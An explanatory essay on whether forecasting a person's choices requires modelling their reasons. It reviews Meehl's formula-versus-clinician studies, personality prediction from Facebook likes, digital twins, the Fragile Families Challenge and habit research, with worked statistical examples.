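# Does predicting a person's choices require modelling their reasons?

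## What counts as predicting a choice and what counts as modelling a reason

Predicting a choice means forecasting which option a particular person will take and then checking the forecast against what the person does. Retailers, streaming services and election campaigns do this, mostly from records of past behaviour, and often predict well without any account of why people act. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this success.

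A travel app might forecast that a commuter will take the bus home on Thursday, even though the train is faster, because most people on his street take the bus on Thursdays, when a market blocks the road from the station. He does take the bus, but he takes it because it stops outside the hospital where his sister is recovering from an operation. He would happily walk through the market. The forecast is right even though the app has no information about his sister.

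A case like this raises two questions. The first is whether accurate prediction ever requires a model of the person's reasons. The second is whether a year of correct Thursday predictions, made without such a model, would entitle the app's makers to say they know what is good for the commuter and to steer him towards a flat on a bus route. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. People often choose badly for reasons that a model could represent accurately, so a predictor that needed their reasons might still reveal little about what is good for them. And even if forecasting doesn't require reasons, some statistical pattern might track what makes a person's life go well, just as another tracks bus rides.

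### Choices, reasons, correlates and shortcuts

A choice is the option a person takes when at least one other was open to them. A reason, as used here, is a consideration, such as a belief, aim or value, that moves the person to make that choice. Philosophers call this a motivating reason, though many use the term more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reserves it for the considerations in light of which someone acts. If a commuter takes the bus to see his sister in hospital, his reason in this stricter sense is that the bus stops there, while his goal of seeing her is a different kind of motivating factor. A forecaster needs both, so the wider sense is more useful here.

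A motivating reason may be a poor justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, meaning a consideration that counts in its favour. A corrupt minister might instead act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The effect on obesity matters to whether the tax is a good idea, but someone forecasting her vote needs to know about the company. In a starker case, Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. Nothing justified the killing, yet a predictor that left out this belief would have left out what moved him. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry adds that explanations in terms of belief and desire support claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as that Othello would not have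 killed Desdemona if he had not believed in the infidelity or had not cared about his honour.

A correlate is any feature statistically associated with a choice, whether or not it helps produce that choice. The habits of the commuter's neighbours are a correlate of his bus rides. The page likes that computers use to judge personality are also correlates. A correlate is a shortcut when it predicts the choice accurately on the available data without tracking what produces it.

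The term "shortcut" comes from machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on held-out pictures, which researchers keep back from training, can't show which rule it learned if those pictures follow the same layout. The network had learned position, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. The article also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly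 from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure on data that differ systematically from the training data. This definition is slightly too narrow for choices. If the market runs every Thursday and the sister stays in hospital, the travel app never fails, but it still relies on a shortcut, which would show only if those conditions changed.

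### Three senses of "modelling reasons"

In the most demanding sense, a predictor models reasons when its builders give it named variables for what the person believes and wants, and it derives the choice from them. Bayesian theory of mind is the standard method of this type. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes how it works. A researcher first writes down how mental states lead to actions, on the assumption that people act so as to get what they want, which lets the model predict actions from mental states. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from actions to mental states:

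$$P(\text{mental state} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{mental state, environment}) \times P(\text{mental state} \mid \text{environment})$$

Suppose an observer thinks it 80% likely that the commuter is avoiding the market and 20% likely that he is visiting someone at the hospital. One Thursday the council cancels the market, and he takes the bus anyway. Someone avoiding the market would do that perhaps one time in ten, and someone visiting the hospital nine times in ten. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching rate gives 0.08 for the market and 0.18 for the hospital, so the probability of the hospital rises from 20% to 69% (0.18 divided by 0.26). Researchers used to design such models by hand for each problem. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a system that proposes a suitable model itself, adjusts it and then carries out the inference.

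A trained system might also encode reasons without anyone having labelled them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looks for this in language models given short stories. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations to tell whether a story's protagonist held a given belief, and whether an all-knowing "oracle" did. Even logistic regression could often recover both, though accuracy varied with the model and the task, and the oracle's belief was generally easier to recover. A slightly more complex probe did better. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the model's output depends on it takes a further experiment, such as altering the activations and observing what changes.

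In the weakest sense, a predictor counts as modelling reasons if it behaves as if it modelled them. An economist can assign the Thursday bus a utility of 2 and the train a utility of 1, say that the commuter maximises utility, and reproduce his choices exactly. Whether such numbers describe anything real is an old dispute. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs that re-describe what people do, and mentalism as the view that they are real in the way that electrons are. They defend mentalism but grant that behaviourism is still influential in economics.

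The answer to the first question can differ across the three senses. The travel app shows that some accurate forecasts don't use explicit variables for beliefs and aims. In the as-if sense, a predictor that got every choice right in every situation would automatically count as modelling reasons, however it worked inside, so a "yes" in that sense tells us little. Evidence matters most for the encoded sense, because a system that learns only to forecast choices might have to form some representation of beliefs and aims to become accurate enough, or correlates alone might be enough.

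### How researchers score accuracy

"Accurate" covers several measures, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on another.

Correlation measures how far forecasts rise and fall with outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose four commuters take 1, 2, 3 and 4 bus rides in a week and a predictor forecasts 2, 1, 4 and 3. The correlation is 0.6. Its square, 0.36, is the variance explained, meaning that a straight-line rule applied to the forecasts would account for 36% of the variation in rides between the four people. Forecasts of 12, 11, 14 and 13 rides would also give a correlation of 0.6, even though each is at least 9 rides too high, because correlation ignores the overall level.

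For yes-or-no choices, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly picked person who took the option had a higher score than a randomly picked person who did not. If two bus riders score 0.9 and 0.4, and three train riders score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the bus rider has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs. The area is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. Halving every score would not change the area, so this measure does not test whether people given a 90% chance of taking the option take it 90% of the time.

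Log-likelihood does test that. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the predictor gave to what happened, and a total nearer zero is better. Suppose the commuter takes the bus on three Thursdays and the train on the fourth. If one predictor gives the bus a probability of 75% each week and another gives it 99%, both are right three times out of four. But the first scores −2.25 and the second scores −4.64, almost all of it from the fourth Thursday.

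The last measure, relative accuracy, divides a predictor's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 8 of 10 survey answers two weeks later, and a predictor matches 7 of the original 10, its relative accuracy is 7/8, or 88%. This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but a predictor can score above 100%. If a person says yes on a random 80% of occasions, they will match their own earlier answer 68% of the time, while a predictor that always says yes will be right 80% of the time, for a relative accuracy of 118%.

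### How much of a score comes from people being alike

A more serious problem with relative accuracy is that a predictor can score high without any information about the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. They recruited 1,052 American adults. Several of the researchers later co-founded or took a stake in a company that develops such simulations. On questions from a long-running national survey, twins given both a person's interview and survey answers matched 72.8% of that person's responses. When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier responses, so the twins' relative accuracy was 92%. Predicting the sample's most common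 answer for everyone matched 59.3% of responses, a relative accuracy of 75%.

A more informative measure is how far a predictor gets from the accuracy of guessing the common answer towards the person's own consistency. Here the twins covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points, or about two thirds, so the personal data clearly helped. The personal data did not help in a set of economic games in which the same people chose how to divide or risk real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average choice in each game and 0.21 for the participants' own retest.

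Many headline accuracy figures are reported without a baseline. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced a public dataset for building digital twins, reports that the twins' accuracy is 87% of the retest benchmark. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues object that this work never compared the twins with simpler predictors, and they ran that comparison on 164 new outcomes. They scored accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the scale's range, so predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

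| What the predictor had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The question and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The question and over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because most of them miss by much less than the full length of the scale. Adding all the information about the person to the bare question raises the score by 0.014. Correlation more than doubles, to 0.197, but the forecasts still explain about 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues use a small example to show that forecasts with equal errors can differ in correlation. Two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Forecasts of 3 and 3 miss by one point each. Forecasts of 3 and 5 also miss by one point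 each, but they put the two people in the right order.

What researchers correlate also matters, because a forecast can score well without using any information about the individual. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 6, 4 and 2, and one person answers 6, 5 and 2. Forecasting the average for that person gives a correlation of 0.96 across the three questions. The same forecast would do nearly as well for most other people, but it does not distinguish between them. Psychologists met this problem when studying how well people judge one another. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022) separates normative accuracy, which is seeing how someone resembles the average person, from distinctive accuracy, which is seeing how they differ from the average. Judges generally score lower on distinctive accuracy, but it is a better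 sign of knowing the individual because it is harder to reach by chance. One remedy, used in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, is to subtract the group's average from each score before making comparisons.

### What "good for a person" can mean

Answering the second question requires an account of what makes a person's life go better for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the main candidates. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, which need not be what they enjoy. Some of them count only, roughly, what the person would want after informed and unhurried reflection. They add this condition because of cases like the orphan who stays on as a monk with no idea what life as a cook or a gardener would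 be like. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better in themselves, and some hold that this is true even for a person who neither wants nor enjoys them.

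## The view that correlates are enough

People who hold this view accept that the commuter has reasons for taking the bus, but claim that a forecaster doesn't need them. They think records of what he and other people have done will predict his rides, and that an account of his reasons will add little to the forecast or make it worse. The view is much older than social media. Its best early evidence comes from clinical psychology, where researchers compared a formula's predictions with those of an expert who had often talked with the person.

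### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a student will drop out or a parolee will commit another crime. In one, a clinician reads the person's file, forms a picture of the person and judges what is likely to happen. In the other, a fixed formula calculates the forecast from the file, much as an insurer calculates a premium from age and driving record. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the clinicians' forecasts were hardly ever more accurate than the formula's.

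Meehl, who practised psychotherapy, wrote in a 1956 paper that clinicians had some unique powers because they were human like their patients. He didn't expect those powers to show in straightforward prediction, and the studies bore him out. He joked that it almost seemed easier to predict what patients would do without talking to them.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than its best-known summary implies. In a 1996 preface to the book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. Those studies came from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, and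 clinicians did clearly better in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Grove judged that Meehl's conclusion had held up very well.

Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which is surprising, because people explain themselves in interviews. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with an example from parole hearings in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met each prisoner and rated the risk of release. Their ratings correlated at most 0.06 with what the parolees went on to do. A formula based on three facts (the type of offence, the number of past convictions and the number of broken prison rules) reached about 0.22. The formula still predicted poorly, explaining about 5% of the variance, but the interviewers' ratings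 explained less than 0.5%.

This is weaker evidence about reasons than it might seem, because Meehl compared ways of combining information, and the information could be of any kind. In one early comparison, on who would recover after shock therapy, the formula's predictions were clearly more accurate than the psychiatrists', but its inputs were the kind of vague impressions psychiatrists form in their daily work. A formula could also include a rating of how much a patient wants to get better, which is a rating of a reason. Lewis Goldberg made a related point in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had diagnosed patients from a personality test. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and the formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but unlike a tired or distracted person, it applied the same weights every time.

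Meehl also described a case where a forecaster should overrule the formula. In his example, the formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then hears that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible forecaster would abandon the 90% estimate, and some grasp of what going to the cinema involves justifies the change. In a 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians find too many such exceptions. When allowed to override a formula, they do so too often and end up less accurate than the formula alone. This is a good argument against letting clinicians override formulas, but it doesn't show that a better forecaster could do without the knowledge needed to see why a broken leg matters.

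### Anderson's "End of Theory"

Meehl's formulas still relied on a psychologist to choose facts that looked relevant. In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine Wired, argued that with enough data nobody has to choose. He wrote that scientists needed theories when data were scarce, and he offered Google as an example of what could replace theories. Google ranked web pages by counting and weighing the links to them, without any account of why one page was better than another, and it matched advertisements to pages without using any knowledge of either. Anderson applied the same reasoning to human behaviour, asking, "Who knows why people do what they do?" In his view, it mattered only that they did it and that companies could record it. He wanted statistics of this kind to replace psychology and sociology, and then much of the rest of science.

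Anderson supported this with a remark he attributed to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, that people can increasingly succeed without models. Norvig later denied saying it and said he disagreed with it.

The replies came within days. Carroll (2008), a physicist, objected in *What Good is a Theory?* that understanding is the point of science, so a method that doesn't provide it fails to meet that goal. That may be right, but someone who only wants to forecast bus rides doesn't share the goal. *The End of Theory?* (2008), from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, is more relevant to forecasters. Anderson had treated the trouble with correlations as the risk of coincidence, which more data would remove. The reply pointed out that a real correlation can still mislead anyone who acts on it. If people who eat spinach are stronger, spinach may build muscle, or weak and ill people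 may dislike spinach. Eating more spinach to get stronger makes sense only in the first case.

Neither reply denies that Google's method worked, but it relied on more theory than Anderson thought. Counting links is a sensible way to rank pages because people usually link to a page when they find it worth reading. Google's designers relied on this assumption about people's reasons, although the computer didn't need to represent those reasons. Once marketers started creating links to climb the rankings, a link became weaker evidence of quality and Google had to adjust its formula.

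### From page likes to a trait score

Anderson had no study of individual people to point to. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) supplied one in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Their data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook application that gave people personality tests and asked whether they would share their data. It included everything the volunteers had "liked" on Facebook, such as bands, brands, films and slogans.

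The method has three steps, and none of them uses any information about why a person liked a page.

The researchers first built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell was 1 if the person liked the page and 0 if not. Nearly all the cells were 0, since people averaged about 170 likes.

They then shrank the table with singular-value decomposition, a technique that replaces the thousands of page columns with 100 new ones, called components. Each component is a weighted mix of pages that tend to attract the same people. Suppose, for example, that three people like both a hiking page and a camping page, and two others like both an opera page and a ballet page. The technique reduces the four columns to two, an "outdoor" score and a "stage" score. Each outdoor fan scores 1.41 on the first and 0 on the second. A newcomer who likes only the camping page scores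 0.71 on the outdoor component, half an outdoor fan's score, so the computer treats him as partly a hiker although he has never liked the hiking page. The labels "outdoor" and "stage" are added here for the reader, and the computer has only the numbers.

Finally, they fitted a regression, which gives each component a weight so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to a known score:

$$\text{predicted trait} = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots + \beta_{100} C_{100}$$

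The *C*s are a person's scores on the components, and the *β*s are the weights. For yes-or-no attributes such as political party, the researchers used logistic regression, which yields a probability. To test the predictions, they split the volunteers into ten groups, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the attributes of people in the tenth, and repeated this until every group had been held out once.

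The model predicted demographic facts best. The area under the curve was 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men and 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans. The area under the curve is not the share of people the model classifies correctly, although according to the abstract the model is correct "in 88% of cases" for men's sexual orientation, and newspapers repeated such figures. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample had listed themselves as interested only in men, so calling every man heterosexual would have been right for about 96% of them. For drinking, smoking and drug use, which are closer to choices, the area was between 0.65 and 0.73.

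Personality was harder to predict from likes. Psychologists usually describe it with the Big Five traits, which are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and at most 0.30 for the other three. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. That conclusion depends on the test's low retest correlation. In their review of the field, *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021) put the usual test–retest correlation for Big Five questionnaires between 0.67 and 0.85.

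The result people remember is that liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score, along with liking "Thunderstorms", "Science" and the satirical television programme "The Colbert Report". According to the University of Cambridge, liking "That Spider is More Scared Than U Are" was associated with not smoking. Obvious clues contributed little to the predictions. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the computer had to combine many weak signals from popular pages, such as Britney Spears.

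Nobody knows why liking the curly fries page correlated with intelligence. Stillwell, quoted by The Week, said that the team hadn't found a reason and that it might be "statistical noise". This is plausible, since only 1,350 of the volunteers had taken the intelligence test. If liking pages had nothing to do with intelligence and someone tested all 55,814 of them, about 56 would still pass a one-in-a-thousand significance test by chance. In a 2013 talk, the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck suggested instead that an intelligent person happened to like the page early and that it then spread among friends, who tend to resemble one another. If so, liking the page would stop predicting intelligence once it became popular with everybody.

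Defenders of correlates can accept either explanation. The correlation of 0.39 for intelligence came from held-out people and from all the pages together, so it holds even if the curly fries result was a fluke. Sinan Aral, an expert on social networks, raised a more serious worry. He told Science News that the computer did best on rather obvious traits and that the team had not compared it with any other technique. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) partly addresses this. It found that likes and status updates predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43, and that they explained a further 6 to 16% of the variance when added to demographic facts such as age and gender.

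### A computer against a person's friends

Aral had also asked for a comparison, which Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell published in 2015. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* examined whether a computer with access only to someone's Facebook likes could judge their personality better than people who knew them. The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. For 17,622 of them, a Facebook friend had also rated their personality.

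The computer used penalised regression this time. It gives each page its own weight, and chooses the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

The first part is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty of *λ* for each unit of weight, so a page keeps its weight only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most pages end up with a weight of zero, which stops the computer from fitting chance patterns in the training data.

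On average, the computer's scores correlated 0.56 with people's self-ratings, and the friends' ratings correlated 0.49. The result depended on how well the friend knew the person and on how many likes the computer had.

| Who judged | Correlation with the person's self-rating | Likes the computer needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 0.45 | 70 |
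| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Husband or wife | 0.58 | 300 |

The average Facebook user had about 227 likes at the time, according to the University of Cambridge, so for a typical person the computer would be more accurate than everyone except the spouse.

Youyou and colleagues also measured how far judges agreed, using 14,410 volunteers whom two friends had rated. The two friends' ratings correlated at 0.38. When the researchers split each person's likes in half at random and built a separate model on each half, the two models correlated at 0.62. The models' higher agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they used the same method, website and kind of training score and so would share many of their errors, while two friends may know someone from quite different settings.

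The other comparison tested predictions of 13 life outcomes and related traits, including substance use, political attitudes, physical health, depression, field of study and size of friendship network. The computer's personality scores predicted all of them except life satisfaction better than the friends' ratings did. They also predicted four of them, including substance use and field of study, better than the person's own questionnaire did. Many claims that algorithms know people better than they know themselves come from this last finding.

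### Objections to the comparison, and replies

The most important objection is that the study measured accuracy against the person's own opinion of himself. If a man thinks he is more open-minded than he is, a friend who judges him correctly scores worse than a computer that reproduces his mistake. A psychologist who had reviewed the study before publication argued, in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, that liking a page is also a way of describing oneself, so the computer was partly linking one self-description to another. Hogan sells personality tests, so it has a stake in the matter, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

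The life outcomes are weaker evidence than they appear, although they are the natural reply because they were not measured by self-rated personality. A personality score that a computer builds from likes is a weighted sum of those likes, some of which concern beer, parties or politicians. Such a score can predict drinking because some of the likes relate to drinking, even if personality plays no part. Most of the outcomes were also self-reported.

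Friends also had a worse instrument. They filled in a 10-item questionnaire, two items for each trait, against 100 items for the self-ratings. Short questionnaires contain more random error, and random error lowers correlations in a known way:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Reliability here is the share of a score's variation that isn't random error. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 for one of the two scores being correlated would by itself lift a correlation of 0.49 to 0.52, almost half the gap between friends and computer. But the short questionnaire probably didn't handicap the friends badly. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) pooled 30 samples in which people judged others' personalities, and agreement with self-ratings ran from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The friends' 0.49 is in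 the middle of that range.

The computer's advantage over friends is also small. Its correlation of 0.56 explains about 31% of the variance in self-ratings, and the friends' correlation of 0.49 explains 24%. Hogan Assessments calculates from these correlations that the computer would correctly guess whether someone is above or below average on a trait 78% of the time, and friends 74.5%. Both percentages are too high, because they come from a rule of thumb that adds half the correlation to 50%. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the true figures are about 69% and 66%.

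The same critique mentions a result that the headlines left out. Friends' ratings still correlated 0.42 with self-ratings after the researchers allowed for the computer's scores, and the computer's scores still correlated 0.38 after they allowed for the friends' ratings. Each therefore held information that the other lacked. The study can't show whether the friends knew something about the person's reasons or had only seen behaviour that never reaches Facebook.

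### Footprint studies since 2015

The computer's 0.56 was unusually high. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, pooled the available studies and found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A later meta-analysis of Facebook studies alone, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits*, found 0.34. Hinds and Joinson found 0.30 across 42 computer studies, lower than the human judges' figure for any of the five traits. These human and computer figures come from different studies of different people, so they don't overturn the direct comparison of 2015, but they suggest that the computer's better performance there depended on a very large sample with many likes per person.

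Some of the published figures are also too high, because many researchers tested their models badly. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers, nearly all on building such predictors, and found that only a fifth reported keeping training, tuning and testing data separate. In a widely used collection of video clips, more than 80% of the test clips came from the same video as a clip in the training data, so a model could score well by recognising the person. Based on the sounder papers, Novikov and colleagues put the highest credible correlation between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait, whereas two different questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate between 0.6 and 0.9. The reviewers also found some signs that predicted traits are less stable over time than questionnaire scores, and that models trained on one kind of text do much worse on another, though still better than chance.

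The most recent and most sceptical estimate comes from Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), who pooled 41 studies in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* and concluded that digital footprints predict about 5% of the variance in personality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. Reported accuracy depended more on a study's rigour than on the type of model or data, and more rigorous studies reported lower accuracy.

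Richer records have not made the predictions much more accurate. In 2020 Clemens Stachl and colleagues published a study of 624 volunteers whose phones had logged their calls, app use, music and movements for 30 days. The logs contained some 25 million events and avoided the problem that likes are partly for show. The models could not predict agreeableness, and for the traits they could predict, the correlations were typically a little under 0.4.

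Language models can read what a person writes and need no training on that person's website, but in tests they have inferred personality only modestly well. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews work in which Peters and Matz gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without any examples to learn from, and obtained average correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with self-ratings. Another team found correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 from written texts, and the model's reported confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) describes a test on transcripts of real interviews, where the best correlation was 0.27. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

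How the text is produced seems to matter a good deal. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with a language model. Correlations averaged about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chat was set up to assess their personality, and were the lowest of all the conditions when the model acted as an ordinary assistant. An assessment chat invites people to talk about what they are like, so its higher correlations may arise because it is close to a spoken questionnaire.

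### From traits to choices

A forecaster who predicts a trait from a person's footprint, and then a choice from the trait, loses accuracy at both steps. Suppose a predicted extraversion score correlates 0.56 with extraversion, and extraversion correlates 0.3 with accepting party invitations. If the score is related to the invitations only through extraversion, the score's correlation with accepting them is 0.56 × 0.3, or about 0.17, which explains 3% of the variance. Advertisers who tailor messages to predicted personality face this problem. Perla and colleagues found that such messages had negligible effects on behaviour, and that the effect of the whole procedure approached zero after they allowed for flaws in the studies.

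Defenders of correlates can respond by simply leaving out the trait. Personality is a theoretical idea from psychology, and Anderson would have had no use for it. A company that wants to know whether someone will click can train a model on clicks. A benchmark by Bojic supports this approach. He asked 1,511 Serbian participants to react to 56 real social media posts each, and compared ways of predicting their reactions. A simple text classifier was better than language models acting as the participants at predicting whether a particular person would like a particular unseen post. The classifier uses word counts, with more weight on rare words, and has no representation of anyone's beliefs or aims. Deciding whether to like a post takes little effort, though, and people do it many times a day in much the same circumstances.

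Forecasts of larger matters over longer periods have been much less accurate. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest based on a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The organisers gave research teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the carer took part in job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes were hidden.

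The score compares a team's errors with the errors from guessing the average outcome for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of the squared errors of the predictions}}{\text{sum of the squared errors of guessing the average}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. Of 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best teams did only slightly better than the organisers' simple regression, which used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the same outcome, or something close to it, at age 9.

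This is strong evidence against Anderson's belief that numbers need no explanation once there are enough of them, at least when the extra data come from asking more questions about the same few thousand people. His defenders can correctly say that 4,242 families is a tiny sample by Google's standards. They can also say that the contest was only partly about choices, because an eviction or a redundancy is mostly somebody else's decision.

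The contest doesn't show that modelling reasons improves prediction, though. The teams were free to use any theory of why families do what they do, and none did much better than the four variables. Some of the same researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the forecasts had missed. They found that it was partly circumstances the surveys had never asked about and partly events that took place after the child turned 9. Even a forecaster who perfectly understood every family's reasons at that point would have missed those later events.

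## The view that many choices have no reasons behind them

Some people hold that many choices have no reasons behind them. This view is more radical than the view that correlates are enough, whose supporters usually grant that people have reasons and say only that a forecaster can ignore them. Some defenders of the more radical view argue that familiar settings trigger much of what people do, without any belief or aim playing a part at the time. Others argue that people make up their reasons afterwards, sincerely, when asked why they acted. If either argument is right, a model of reasons can't improve forecasts of those choices, because it would represent something that has no influence on them.

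### How a setting comes to trigger behaviour

Psychologists call behaviour of the first kind a habit. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) describes habits as automatic responses to cues, which may be features of the setting or the person's own previous action. People learn habits through repetition, in the memory system that also stores skills.

Suppose a nurse starts work on a new ward. At first she cleans her hands at each door because she doesn't want to infect anyone, and she has to remember to do it. Each repetition strengthens the link between the door and the movement. After some weeks, the door alone is enough to make her reach for the dispenser, even while she is thinking about lunch. Researchers who study animal learning describe this as a change in what the animal has learned. At first the animal connects a stimulus (the door), a response (cleaning) and an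 outcome (clean hands). Once the habit has formed, the stimulus produces the response through a link that no longer includes the outcome.

Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, tried to measure how much of ordinary life works like this. They gave students at Texas A&M University a watch that chimed every hour, and asked them to write down what they were doing and thinking at each chime. An action counted as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of the behaviour recorded by 70 students over one day, and 43% of that recorded by 209 others over two days. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*, put the figure at about 45% across students and people from the wider community. The share may be lower for shopping. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Habitual purchase and consumption*,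 cite an older finding that about a quarter of housewives' supermarket purchases repeated earlier choices.

While performing habits, the students were thinking about something unrelated 60% of the time in the first study and 51% in the second. During less frequent actions in less regular places, the figures were 29% and 36%.

These studies measured repetition and attention, but a person can have a reason for something he does repeatedly and without thinking about it. If the commuter whose sister is in hospital took the bus there every day, he would count as acting from habit and might well think about football on the way, but his reason for going would still be to see her.

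### Past behaviour against intention

If habits don't depend on what people want at the time, past behaviour should predict them better than stated intentions do. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, tested this by pooling 64 earlier studies. Intentions are plans rather than reasons, but people form them from what they believe and value, so they are the closest measure of reasons in most of these studies.

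The main comparison was between two groups of results. Eight were about things people can do every day or week in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, attending class or drinking milk. The other six were about things that come up once or twice a year in changing settings, such as giving blood, voting or getting a flu jab.

Past behaviour and intention overlap, because people who exercise often also tend to say they will exercise. Regression separates the two, because the weight on each allows for the other. With two predictors, the weight on past behaviour is:

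$$\beta_{\text{past}} = \frac{r_{\text{past, future}} - r_{\text{intention, future}} \times r_{\text{past, intention}}}{1 - r_{\text{past, intention}}^2}$$

For the frequent behaviours, future behaviour correlated 0.64 with past behaviour and 0.59 with intention, and past behaviour and intention correlated 0.70 with each other. The weight on past behaviour is therefore (0.64 − 0.59 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.45. The last two rows of the table follow from the same pooled correlations.

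| | Frequent behaviour, stable setting | Rare behaviour, changing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on past behaviour | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Weight on intention | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Variance explained by past behaviour alone | 41% | 14% |
| Variance explained by both | 45% | 46% |

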